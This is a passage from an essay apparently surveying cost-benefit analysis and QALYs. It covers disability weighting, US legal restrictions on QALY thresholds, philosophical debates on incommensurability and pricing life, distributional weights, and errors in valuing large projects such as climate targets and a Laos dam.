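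In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* (2002), Paul Menzel, Paul Dolan and colleagues drew a useful distinction between ways of adapting. Some people learn new skills, take up different activities or find other goals that they value, and there is nothing second-rate about the resulting satisfaction. Others deny how limited they are or forget what full health was like, and their ratings deserve more caution. An analyst cannot tell from a rating of 0.9 which kind of adaptation produced it.

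Researchers have measured mood directly to test whether patients who report good spirits really are in good spirits or have redefined "good". *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (Jason Riis and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 matched healthy people, all of whom recorded their mood on handheld computers when prompted at random moments over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, and much better than healthy people had predicted. This is evidence that the patients really were in reasonable spirits.

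Other findings make full adaptation doubtful. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in large German and British surveys and found that those who became disabled reported a lasting drop in life satisfaction. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues asked current and former patients about colostomies, in which surgeons redirect the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Former patients, whose bowels had since been reconnected, gave life with a colostomy a lower weight than current patients did. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, but they might have remembered the bad days more clearly than the good ones.

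These results don't show that any one group is the right one to set the weights, partly because a QALY calculation uses the same weight to value prolonging someone's life and relieving her condition. Her own view that her life is good should count for a great deal in deciding whether to prolong it, even if she has scaled down her ambitions. But she may be less able to say what she is missing, so people who have recovered are worth asking when the decision is whether to relieve her condition.

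### What American law forbids

American governments faced this objection well before the council wrote its report. In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid to more poor people by covering fewer treatments. In 1990 a state commission ranked over 1,600 treatments by a formula that combined cost, length of benefit and quality of life. Capping a tooth ranked above removing an inflamed appendix because tooth caps were so cheap. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, David Hadorn attributed the public outrage over the ranking to the Rule of Rescue, Albert Jonsen's name for the impulse to save a life in danger regardless of efficiency.

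The commission reordered the list, partly by hand, but its measure of benefit still drew on a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations. In August 1992 the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused to approve the plan. His department said that it rested partly on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey ratings and won approval for a revised list in March 1993, so the decision did not prevent a state from ranking treatments. The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL) still cites the decision in its campaign against QALYs.

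Congress passed a narrower ban in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act added section 1182 to the Social Security Act. Section 1182 bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which the Affordable Care Act created to compare treatments, from using dollars per QALY as a threshold for what is cost-effective or recommended. The ban also covers similar measures that discount "the value of a life because of an individual's disability". The health secretary may not use such a threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), an advocacy group, describes the provision as barring QALYs from Medicare, but the text concerns their use as a threshold. It doesn't stop researchers from calculating QALYs, and it doesn't apply to private insurers or state Medicaid programmes.

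The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) has a wider reach. It implements a 1973 law against disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals. Its provision on value assessment, 45 CFR 84.57, forbids recipients to use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to get it.

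A recipient breaks this rule only if its measure discounts added years of life because of disability and it uses that measure to deny or restrict care. A Medicaid programme that turned down the second £200,000 patient because she gained only 6 QALYs would meet both conditions. A programme that used the same weights to compare two treatments for back pain would not, since neither treatment lengthens life. A university that published a cost per QALY but did not use it to deny or restrict care would not break the rule either. The provision does not name QALYs, and it also covers other measures with the same effect.

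The rule took effect on 8 July 2024. That September, Texas and sixteen other states asked a federal court to set it aside, though they mainly objected to parts other than the section on value assessment, including the discussion of gender dysphoria. The rule makes its provisions severable, so the value assessment section could remain in force even if a court struck down others. A later administration could also withdraw the rule through new rulemaking, whereas only Congress can repeal section 1182. The House of Representatives voted in February 2024 to extend the ban on QALY thresholds to Medicaid and other federal health programmes, but the Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

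Drug companies have their own reason to welcome such bans, because an insurer without a cost-effectiveness threshold has one less argument against a high price. This doesn't make the disability objection wrong, and campaigners had been making it for decades.

### Can another measure avoid the problem?

Giving the disabled patient a weight of 1.0 would bring the cost of her ten years down to £20,000 per QALY, the same as anyone else's, but it would also remove the measured benefit of curing her disability. At a weight of 0.6, relieving her disability for ten years gains 4 QALYs, so an £80,000 cure costs £20,000 per QALY. If her weight is already 1.0, the cure gains no QALYs and the NHS should pay nothing for it. Peter Ubel and colleagues concluded in 2000 that "the QALY model has us trapped", and John and colleagues call the problem the QALY trap.

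Using disabled people's own weights makes extending their lives more cost-effective but curing their disabilities less so. If they put the weight at 0.8, her ten added years cost £25,000 per QALY instead of £33,333, but the £80,000 cure now costs £40,000 per QALY instead of £20,000. Ari Ne'eman, a disability rights advocate, told the National Council on Disability that using the public's weights directs more money to relieving disability, while using disabled people's weights directs more to prolonging life. He asked whether a system that forces this choice is a good one.

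Two newer measures try to avoid valuing added years of life less for disabled people. The equal value of life years gained, which ICER publishes alongside the cost per QALY, gives every patient's added years the same weight. It uses ordinary QALY weights only for improvements during years that patients would have lived anyway. ICER sets the common weight at 0.851, an average for the American public. Anirban Basu, Josh Carlson and David Veenstra proposed the other measure, health years in total, in 2020. It counts each added year as 1, then adds any improvement in quality of life over current care, across the whole of the longer life.

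The table applies all three measures to the £200,000 treatment, with a third patient whom it would both save and cure.

| Patient | QALYs | Equal value of life years gained | Health years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, gains ten years | 10 (£20,000 each) | 10 (£20,000 each) | 10 (£20,000 each) |
| Disabled, gains ten years, stays at 0.6 | 6 (£33,333 each) | 10 (£20,000 each) | 10 (£20,000 each) |
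| Disabled, gains ten years, rises from 0.6 to 1.0 | 10 (£20,000 each) | 10 (£20,000 each) | 14 (£14,286 each) |

Both alternatives treat the first two patients alike. Equal value, however, gives no credit for curing the third, because all of her improved health comes in the years added to her life. The NHS would therefore pay more for two drugs than for one drug with the same combined effect. At £20,000 a unit, it would pay up to £200,000 for a drug that saved her life and another £80,000 for a second drug that then cured her, but only up to £200,000 for a single drug that did both. John and colleagues make this objection to an earlier proposal by Ubel and colleagues, who wanted to value saving lives and curing illness as separate decisions.

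Health years in total avoids that inconsistency, since 10 and 4 make 14. Its drawback is that it scores the first and third patients differently, even though both go on to live ten years in full health. The formerly disabled patient scores 14 and the healthy one 10. John and colleagues, who did not discuss this measure, say they know of no philosopher who defends valuing equal outcomes unequally in this way.

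Either measure can also contradict the preferences of the person it is meant to protect. Suppose that the disabled patient could have ten years in her current health or seven in full health. If she values a year in her current health at 0.6 of a healthy year, the ten years are worth six healthy years to her, so she would choose the seven. Equal value gives the seven healthy years a score of 7 and the ten years a score of 10, while health years in total gives them 9.8 and 10. Under both measures, the treatment she doesn't want scores higher.

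In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord argue that every possible ranking has some fault of this kind. In their example, a clinic can treat only one of two young women. Alice would live 45 years, blind. Beth could live either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and she strongly prefers the 35. Treating Alice provides a smaller benefit than giving Beth 60 years in the same condition. Giving Beth the 60 years overrides her wishes without benefiting anyone. Giving her the 35 sighted years favours her over Alice, who would have lived longer, only because Alice would be blind. Anyone who rejects all three choices has circular preferences.

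Beckstead and Ord give an example of what a circle would mean in practice. A doctor who has all three medicines is about to inject Beth with the one that preserves her sight. The bottle for Beth's other treatment, which nobody was going to use, then breaks. Beth can no longer get 60 years, so Alice now has the longest life on offer, and the doctor has to treat Alice instead. They conclude that discrimination against the disabled patient may be the least bad of the faults, and that the case for abandoning QALYs is much weaker than it first appears.

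John and colleagues accept that one of the principles has to be given up, but they would give up a different one. They think a smaller benefit can be the right choice if it goes to someone who is worse off. They propose a moderate prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people whose lives have gone worse. For the disabled patient with 6 QALYs to gain, a weight of 1.3 would reduce the cost per weighted QALY from £33,333 to about £25,600, and a weight of 1.67 would close the gap. A cure would still get full credit, because the weight applies to that gain too.

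NICE's severity weights don't do this, even though they also favour the badly off. They depend on how much future health a patient will lose without treatment. If both £200,000 patients would otherwise die at once, both would lose all their future health and qualify for the top weight of 1.7. The cost per QALY falls to about £11,800 for the healthy patient and £19,600 for the disabled one, so both would get the treatment at this price, but the ratio between the costs stays the same. At twice the price, they would be about £23,500 and £39,200.

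Giving disabled patients a larger weight would leave less care for other people. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for about £20,000, spending £200,000 on the second patient gives her 6 QALYs while other people, some of them also disabled, lose 10. The National Council on Disability hoped to avoid a single formula by using multi-criteria decision analysis, in which a committee scores and weights each benefit separately. The committee could then consider things that the EQ-5D leaves out, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give longer life relative to better health.

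ICER's practice of publishing both the cost per QALY and the cost per equal-value year seems a sensible way to handle this. If a drug costs £33,333 per QALY and £20,000 per equal-value year, a committee can see that the disability weight is the only reason to reject it. Its members would then have to either refuse it publicly for that reason or fund it.

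## Can life, health, liberty and nature be put on one scale?

The dispute over disability was mostly about which weights to use. Other critics reject the scale itself, but they often fail to distinguish three claims that need separate answers.

Suppose a water company wants to flood an ancient oak wood to make a reservoir. One objection, incommensurability, is that water and woodland share no unit, so no sum of money can equal the wood's worth. A stronger objection, incomparability, is that neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good. A third objection is moral, that putting a price on the wood degrades it even if the price is accurate. Philosophers use "incommensurability" and "incomparability" inconsistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

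Things that share a unit can be ranked, but some things can be ranked without one. Prize judges can agree that one novel is better than another without agreeing that it is 1.4 times as good. The moral objection to pricing something can hold whether or not it can be ranked or measured in a common unit. A woman might know exactly what sum would make her miss her best friend's wedding and still think it shameful to name it. Lacking a common unit is a serious problem for CBA even when things can be ranked, because CBA has to add values together. An official who knows only that a wood is worth more than a car park and less than a hospital can't add its value to the cost of a reservoir.

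### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The best-known argument for incomparability uses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Nadia could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls the reasoning the small-improvement argument, and in Nadia's case it runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
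2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So they were not equally good.

The argument is a problem for any scoring system, whether it uses money or QALYs. If the legal career scores 100 and the musical career is neither better nor worse, the musical career must score 100 too. If the extra £500 then raises law to 101, law scores higher than music, which contradicts the third step. As *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out, when neither item is better and they are not equally good, no assignment of numbers can show where each belongs in the ranking.

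Sceptics attack the first step, arguing that one career may be better and Nadia doesn't know which. If she thinks law could deserve a score anywhere from 80 to 120, another £500 doesn't help her work out where in that range it falls, and her hesitation reflects only her ignorance. Ignorance probably explains much of the hesitation in public policy, where nobody knows how often the reservoir will be needed. It is a less convincing explanation when someone knows both options well and still can't rank them.

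Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they can still be compared. She adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her other example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone on it, including Michelangelo.

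Arguments that proceed by small steps are risky. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's line of sculptors relies on the vagueness of "comparable" in the same way. This is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't show that parity is impossible.

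The philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness explains the original puzzle. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for some there is no definite answer, even if we count every hair. Similarly, law might be clearly worse for Nadia at £30,000 a year and clearly better at £300,000, with no definite answer at many salaries in between.

Broome argues that incomparability cannot exist alongside this vagueness. Suppose there were a band of salaries at which neither career was better. Its upper edge would presumably be blurred, so at some salaries it would be false that music was better but not quite false that law was. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds, roughly, that in such a case law simply is better. That would make the edge sharp, and since Broome is sure that the edges are blurred, he concludes that there is no such band. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004)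 calls the principle dubious. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* derives a contradiction from it whenever anything is a borderline case. But in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends Broome's conclusion without the principle, arguing that ordinary vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these choices.

Chang replies that the two kinds of case feel different to the person deciding. If we must call a borderline man bald or not bald, we can toss a coin and the question is settled. If Nadia tosses a coin to decide which career to call better, she still seems to face a question about how to live. This difference is suggestive, but it may only reflect that choosing a career matters more than deciding whether someone counts as bald.

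### What happens to a rule that needs one total?

Suppose the reservoir's benefits exceed its other costs by £50 million, and reasonable people would value the wood at anything from £20 million to £80 million. If they disagree only because they lack information, a correct total exists and research could bring analysts closer to it. If the comparison is vague, there is no fact about which figure in the range is right, so it is neither true nor false that the reservoir is the better option. On Chang's view the two options may be on a par, in which case an analyst who put the reservoir £10 million ahead would be reporting a difference that does not exist.

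These views often lead to the same decision. A surplus of £100 million from the reservoir would exceed every reasonable value for the wood, and a surplus of £10 million would fall below all of them, so the calculation can settle both cases. The views differ on what to do when the surplus is somewhere in between. An official who simply doesn't know the wood's value should consider paying for more research. If the problem is vagueness or parity, no survey can remove it, and someone will have to choose.

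The economist Amartya Sen's rule for such cases is to pick any option that is not worse than another. Raz likewise thinks that a choice between incommensurable options can be rationally justified, as Boot (2017) notes. But a series of such choices can leave people worse off. A council could give up a wood of 100 hectares for a reservoir, and a later council could give up the reservoir for a wood of 90 hectares. If the reservoir is incomparable with both woods, each decision is permissible, yet the town has lost ten hectares for nothing. Broome answers that a council that chose the reservoir over 100 hectares has implicitly rejected 90 as well, and should stick to that unless it repudiates its earlier decision. Chang says that people can commit to one of two options that are on a par, which creates a reason to stick with it. Governments can do something similar by publishing their reasons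 and treating them as precedents, although a new government may be elected to repudiate them.

### Must we value everything in the same way?

Some philosophers think that people who put everything on a common scale misunderstand what it means to value things. Raz asks us to imagine being offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and he thinks that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of being a companion. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum. Nor does he think that people who take the money are irrational, but he thinks they have made themselves unfit for that kind of relationship.

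Elizabeth Anderson gives a broader account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and that people value things through different attitudes. We may love a friend, admire a painting or merely use a hammer. She argues that an overall comparison between two goods is true or false only if making it serves some practical purpose, and often it serves none. Ranking every work of art by its beauty, for example, would be a waste of time. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owed her mother and her friend, rather than estimate their total values.

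Chang replies that people sometimes have to make the comparisons that Anderson finds pointless. A museum with £1 million to spend, for example, has to choose among the paintings it is offered. She adds that two goods can be comparable without having any single property in common. I find Anderson persuasive about friends and mothers, but a health department is closer to the museum. It has duties to both patients with cancer and patients with depression, and knowing this doesn't settle how to divide the money between them.

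Cass Sunstein applied these ideas to law in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994). He argued that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees, and that a single metric can distort their considered judgements about how to value them. Laws also express such judgements. A ban on selling votes, for example, treats voting as a responsibility that citizens share rather than as property, even though a poor voter and a rich buyer might both gain from a sale. Sunstein's argument left room for officials to choose rationally, but he wanted them to see a policy's different effects set out separately, because a single figure hides what they are giving up. He later became one of the best-known defenders of CBA and ran the White House's regulatory office under Barack Obama.

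### Does a price degrade what it measures?

In early 1981, around the time Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to compare costs with benefits, the political scientist Steven Kelman attacked the practice in the magazine *Regulation*. His article, *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argued that an action can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits. He imagined a man who promises a dying friend in the Arctic that he will return in ten years and light a candle there. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the journey would be miserable. Kelman thought most of us would not call the journey wrong, but an analyst who added up the consequences would have to.

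Kelman also objected to pricing things that nobody sells. He compared CBA to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. People can emphasise the value of something by declaring it "not for sale", and putting a price on it removes that option. A price also invites people to keep reconsidering whether they would sell. If someone asked you every week how much you would take for your vote, you might eventually name a figure.

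Another complaint is that analysts infer prices from private behaviour, such as the wages people accept for dangerous work, although citizens may want their government to do better than they do themselves. People who smoke may still want strict limits on pollution, and people with racial prejudices may support laws against discrimination. This is true, but it does not establish how much more safety people want from government than they buy privately. In their reply to Kelman, the economists Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito pointed out that any objective way of finding this out would itself belong in a CBA.

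In *Pricing the Priceless*, Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) argued against CBA in environmental law. They said that analysts who value a small risk and then multiply it up to a whole death are measuring the wrong thing, because the people who die lose their lives, not a tiny amount of safety. They also argued that the method favours whatever is easy to count. Companies can usually estimate the cost of a filter, but a healthy river or a child's undamaged intelligence may have no agreed price, and officials then tend to treat its value as zero. As an example of awkward pricing, they cited an EPA analysis of arsenic in drinking water that valued non-fatal bladder cancer by what people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis.

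Ackerman and Heinzerling's point about zeros seems to me the most damaging of these, since it describes something that regularly happens. But it doesn't support the EPA's 2026 decision to stop pricing the benefits of cleaner air. They wanted officials to take unpriced deaths more seriously, whereas the agency kept the costs in dollars and left the deaths out. Their complaint about risk is weaker because, as Schelling observed, most safety programmes offer a small reduction in many people's risk.

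Kelman's claim that pricing things lowers their value is partly psychological, and experiments can at least show how people react. In *The psychology of the unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues told participants about Robert, a hospital administrator, and Johnny, a five-year-old who would die without a liver transplant. Some participants read that the transplant would cost $1 million, which the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. Others read that Robert could save either Johnny or another boy who was equally ill. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose, and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

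Participants respected Robert more if he had agonised over a choice between two boys, but thought worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a boy and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. Tetlock calls the exchange of a life for money a taboo trade-off and the choice between two lives a tragic one. Participants who had read about a taboo trade-off also tended to want to make up for it, for example by helping a campaign for organ donation.

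These were reactions to short invented stories, and outrage doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. The $1 million would have bought equipment and doctors, which also save lives, so Robert's supposedly taboo choice was really a tragic one between the lives of different patients, some of them unidentified. A health service can estimate what the other patients lose. If it gains one QALY for every £20,000 it spends, spending £1 million on one child deprives other patients of 50 QALYs, and an administrator who thinks hard about that is not being callous. It is harder to convert the cost of an air-pollution rule into lost health, because the money comes from shareholders and customers who would mostly have spent it on other things.

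The experiments suggest why officials might avoid writing trade-offs down. If the public punishes officials for having thought about money, it is safest for them to save Johnny quickly, even if the hospital later runs short of equipment.

### Does every choice reveal a price anyway?

Economists often answer that nobody can avoid pricing life. If a regulator approves a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion, it has in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Kelman replied that this confuses two ways of thinking. A CBA starts with an exchange rate between money and lives and derives the decision from it, whereas an official who simply judges that the rule is right never uses an exchange rate, and someone else works one out afterwards.

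Kelman is right, and the economists' argument has a further gap. Each decision implies only an upper or lower limit on the value of a life, and the limits from several decisions may conflict. Suppose the same regulator rejects a rule that would have saved 50 lives for $250 million. The first decision implies that a life is worth at least $10 million, and the second that it is worth no more than $5 million, so no single value fits both. Choices can reveal a common scale only if they are consistent enough to fit one, so the fact that people choose doesn't prove that such a scale exists.

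But the same example shows that inconsistency can mean fewer lives saved. If the regulator relaxed the first rule by a quarter, and that lost a quarter of the benefit, the rule would save 75 lives for $750 million. The regulator could then adopt the second rule with the remaining $250 million and save 125 lives in all for the same $1 billion. Butters, Calfee and Ippolito's main reply to Kelman was that a regulator who refuses to do this calculation can fail to save lives that could have been saved.

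This is a very strong argument, but for something narrower than full CBA. Finding the extra 25 lives requires comparing lives with lives, which hardly anyone thinks is impossible. A regulator could still have reasons to treat some deaths differently, for instance because the victims had no choice about the risk. The comparison doesn't require a price for an oak wood, or settle whether the regulator should spend $1 billion on safety at all. That decision requires weighing lives against other things, and the result will imply at least a rough limit on what a life is worth.

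The magazine published several other replies in its next issue. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, DeLong wrote that the aim is to improve difficult decisions, and that "no sensible analyst lets himself become the prisoner of the numbers". The economist Robert Solow, who had himself written that admitting certain things can be exchanged might be socially destructive, suggested replacing "willingness to pay" with "willingness to sacrifice". Money is then only a convenient measure of the other good things people must give up. This makes the analysis seem much less like buying and selling, but the analyst still has to find a common measure for what people gain and what they sacrifice.

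On this modest view, CBA informs a decision but does not determine it. Cowen, also an economist, describes it as showing policymakers the available trade-offs, with efficiency as one value among several. He adds that this version is easier to defend but does little to reform regulation, where bad incentives and poor information cause much of the harm.

Whether the number stays advisory depends on the rules around it. American law bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets air-quality limits, so the agency's calculation there was only information. At NICE, the cost per QALY alone predicted 82% of decisions. A critic who thinks some values don't fit on the scale has much less reason to object to the EPA's practice than to NICE's, provided that officials see the unpriced effects as clearly as the priced ones.

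### Whose money counts?

Even people who accept a common scale may object to using willingness to pay as the measure, because rich people can pay more. Suppose Ben spends £60,000 a year and Asha spends £15,000. A new road would save Ben time worth £400 a year but bring noise to Asha's street, which she would pay up to £200 a year to avoid. The road passes plain CBA with a net gain of £200 a year.

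Asha's £200 is a larger sacrifice for her than it would be for Ben. If marginal utility diminishes with a curvature parameter η, a pound is worth (60,000/15,000)^η = 4^η times as much to Asha as to Ben. The analyst can multiply her loss by that weight and express everything in Ben's pounds.

| Method | Ben's gain | Asha's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBA (η = 0) | £400 | £200 | +£200 |
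| Weighted, η = 1 | £400 | £800 | −£400 |
| Weighted, η = 2 | £400 | £3,200 | −£2,800 |

The road fails at any η above 0.5. The table also shows that at η = 1, Ben would pay £800 to avoid a noise that disturbed him as much as it disturbs Asha. If planners were choosing between their streets, plain CBA would therefore send the road past her house, although both would suffer equally.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler wants regulators to replace CBA with a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how well off each person is. *A Better Calculus for Regulators* (2017) works through the difference for rules that reduce risks. In its simplest form the formula is

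W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where u₁ is the well-being of the first person, u₂ that of the second, and so on. If g leaves well-being unchanged, W is the utilitarian total, and for small changes it gives the same verdicts as the weights in the table. If g rises more and more slowly, as a square root does, the formula also gives priority to people who are badly off, over and above the fact that money does them more good.

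For example, let well-being be the natural logarithm of yearly spending divided by £1,000, so that Asha's is about 2.7 and Ben's about 4.1. If g is the square root, a small loss of well-being to Asha counts about 1.23 times as much as the same loss to Ben. Her £200 loss then counts as roughly £980 instead of £800. This extra priority depends on the level of spending at which well-being is set to zero. If that level is £10,000 a year instead of £1,000, the factor is 2.1, and her loss counts as about £1,680. An analyst who uses this method has to defend a zero point as well as a value of η.

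A common objection is that agencies have no authority to make such choices, which belong to elected politicians. But plain CBA also makes a choice by setting η at zero. This assumes that an extra dollar benefits everyone equally, which few economists would defend. Politicians have in a sense already settled the matter twice, since the US government's 2023 guidance recommended weights and the version now in force does not.

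Economists also argue that taxes can help the poor more cheaply than weighting can. If the road goes ahead and Ben pays Asha £300 a year, each is £100 better off, whereas if a weighted rule blocks the road, neither gains. The argument holds if Ben pays, but tax systems are fairly good at targeting people by income and not by whether they live beside a new road, so in practice Asha may get nothing. The best policy is to build the road and compensate her, but weighting is a reasonable second best if nobody will pay the compensation.

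### What can no weight express?

Weights can change how much each person's loss counts, but they can't express a rule against doing certain things to a person for the sake of a larger total. In one of Kelman's examples, a police chief frames an innocent man because the conviction will frighten real thieves. If the man's suffering counts as much as 1,000 thefts, the calculation favours framing him once the conviction prevents 1,001. Raising the weight to a million only raises the number of thefts required. A right not to be framed is what philosophers call a constraint, and it is supposed to hold however many thefts the conviction would prevent.

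Giving the violation infinite weight doesn't solve the problem. Every large building project carries some risk of killing a worker, so if any chance of a death counted as an infinite loss, governments could build none of them. Infinite weight also wouldn't capture what a constraint forbids. Suppose a police chief could stop two other chiefs from each framing an innocent person by framing one himself. Under a formula that treats framing as extremely bad, he should do it, because one case is better than two, whereas a constraint forbids him from framing anyone.

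Constraints can also matter in pollution policy, where nobody intends to hurt anyone. One factory might expose a single neighbour to a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death, while another exposes 1,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 each. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, or $117,000 of harm a year if the value of a statistical life is $11.7 million. If all the neighbours have the same income, distributional weights make no difference. Yet the single neighbour can complain that the factory is sacrificing her for everyone else's benefit, while each of the 1,000 faces a risk that most people accept in daily life.

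Defenders of CBA have two replies. Solow pointed out that the standard textbooks already allow ethical and political principles to override the calculation, and that no serious economist would use CBA to abolish free speech. DeLong argued that talk of rights is unhelpful when safety is a matter of degree. A "right to a safe and healthy workplace" seems to require zero risk, which no employer can provide. He asked readers to imagine a clean-air rule that spares one asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminates 1,000 jobs, and then one that spares 1,000 asthmatics but eliminates one job. Anyone who thinks these rules raise different moral questions is already taking quantities into account.

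Kelman had conceded much of this, since he thought that most rights are not absolute and that officials must weigh them when they conflict. The sensible conclusion is that constraints should limit which options enter the calculation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does roughly this. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Below those levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Under that rule, the factory with one neighbour could not normally operate, and whether the other factory could would depend on the cost of making the 1,000 safer.

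## What goes wrong when the change is not small?

People who accept a common scale still have to choose its prices, and analysts take them from today's world. The price of cleaner air, a quieter street or a lower risk of death is what one more unit is worth to people with their present incomes, given how much they already have. Most rules and roads barely change incomes or supplies, so the price of one more unit is a good guide to the value of all the units they add. But a change that made everyone ten times richer, or exposed a whole population to a one-in-ten chance of death, would alter the prices used to judge it.

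### The error in using today's prices

Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, write the error down exactly. Let *c* be a person's consumption without a project, Δ the amount the project adds, and u(c) the utility of consuming *c*. Then

u(c + Δ) = u(c) + u′(c)Δ + Ω

where u′(c) is the utility of one extra pound today and Ω is whatever remains. Conventional CBA counts u′(c)Δ and drops Ω. This is a first-order approximation, which follows a straight line touching the utility curve at today's consumption. If Ω is zero, a project with a positive discounted surplus always raises total welfare. That holds for any size of project only when the curvature parameter η is zero, and Dietz and Hepburn say that very few economists would put η much below 0.5.

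If η is 1, utility is logarithmic, and the gain from a change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old consumption. The table measures gains and losses in units of one year's present consumption at today's prices.

| Consumption becomes | Value at today's prices | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as large | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 times as large | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 times as large | 9.00 | 2.30 |
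| Half as large | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| A tenth as large | −0.90 | −2.30 |

Valuing changes at today's prices overstates the 10% rise by about 5%, which might tip only a close decision. It puts the tenfold rise at almost four times its true value. It also understates large losses, which makes big gambles look much too attractive. An even chance of ten times the consumption or a tenth of it is worth 4.05 at today's prices, the average of 9 and −0.9. Its true value is zero if η is 1. If η is 2, the gain is worth 0.9 and the loss −9, so the gamble is worth −4.05.

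Using the prices after the change is no better. A person who is ten times richer values an extra pound a tenth as much, so the tenfold rise would score 0.9 instead of 9. The true value lies between the two, and an analyst can find it only by adding up the value of each extra pound as the person gets richer.

Large projects distort the discount rate in a similar way. Economists often set the rate at δ + ηg, where δ is a rate for discounting future utility, η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and g is the growth of consumption. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%, and $1,000 in thirty years is worth $412 today. If the project raises growth to 5%, the rate becomes 6% and the same $1,000 is worth $174. The analyst needs a growth forecast to set the rate, but that forecast depends on whether the project goes ahead.

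Other prices can change too. In *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis*, an earlier version of their work, Dietz and Hepburn (2010) observe that many projects are meant to change relative prices. They add that Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen raised the problem of size in a 1972 manual on project evaluation, with Egypt's Aswan dam as a possible example, but that hardly anyone then measured how serious the errors might be.

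### A climate target and a dam in Laos

Dietz and Hepburn measured them in two cases. One was a worldwide programme to hold carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 420 parts per million, which they evaluated over 200 years with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They added up utility with and without the programme to find its true value, then compared this with three conventional calculations. Each used a discount rate based on a different growth path: one with unchecked climate change, one with the programme in place, and a hypothetical one where emissions continue but do no damage.

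With η at 0.5 and utility discounted at 1% a year, the conventional method undervalued the programme by about $25 trillion, or roughly 30% of its true value. This is in the opposite direction from the tenfold rise in the table. It happens because Dietz and Hepburn define the true value as the single sum that would do people as much good today as the programme does over two centuries, and marginal utility would diminish over so large a sum. Matching the programme therefore takes more dollars than today's value of a dollar suggests.

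With η at 1, a very common choice, the programme still raised welfare, but two of the three conventional calculations gave it a negative value. Both discounted the benefits too heavily because they assumed a future richer than the one that unchecked climate change would bring. One of them used the imaginary path without damage, as many earlier studies had. The surplus was small at this value of η, and Dietz and Hepburn warn against putting much confidence in small surpluses from such uncertain models. But the conventional approach was widespread. In a 2005 review, 62 of 103 estimates of the value of cutting emissions ignored any effect of the cuts on growth.

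The other case was Nam Theun II, a hydroelectric dam in Laos completed in 2010. By the World Bank's figures, its yearly net effect ranged from −$240 million during construction to $250 million in operation, in a country that consumed about $2.5 billion a year. For values of η up to 1.5, the conventional method got the size of the surplus wrong but its sign right. For values between 3 and 3.75, it could get the sign wrong too. A discount rate based on expected growth without the dam could show a surplus when the dam would reduce welfare, and a rate based on expected growth with the dam could show a loss when it would raise welfare. Those values of η are high, though some economists defend them.

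Dietz and Hepburn propose forecasting consumption with and without the project and comparing total utility directly, as economists also do when they model advanced AI. For the dam, they needed little more than public data on growth and population. The method corrects errors of this kind but requires many more assumptions. An analyst of a very large change has to assume how rich the country will be in 2100 and how fast the value of money falls as people get richer, neither of which a highway agency needs to know to value a bypass. The answer may depend more on these assumptions than on anything known about the project.

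### Why the value of a statistical life cannot be scaled up

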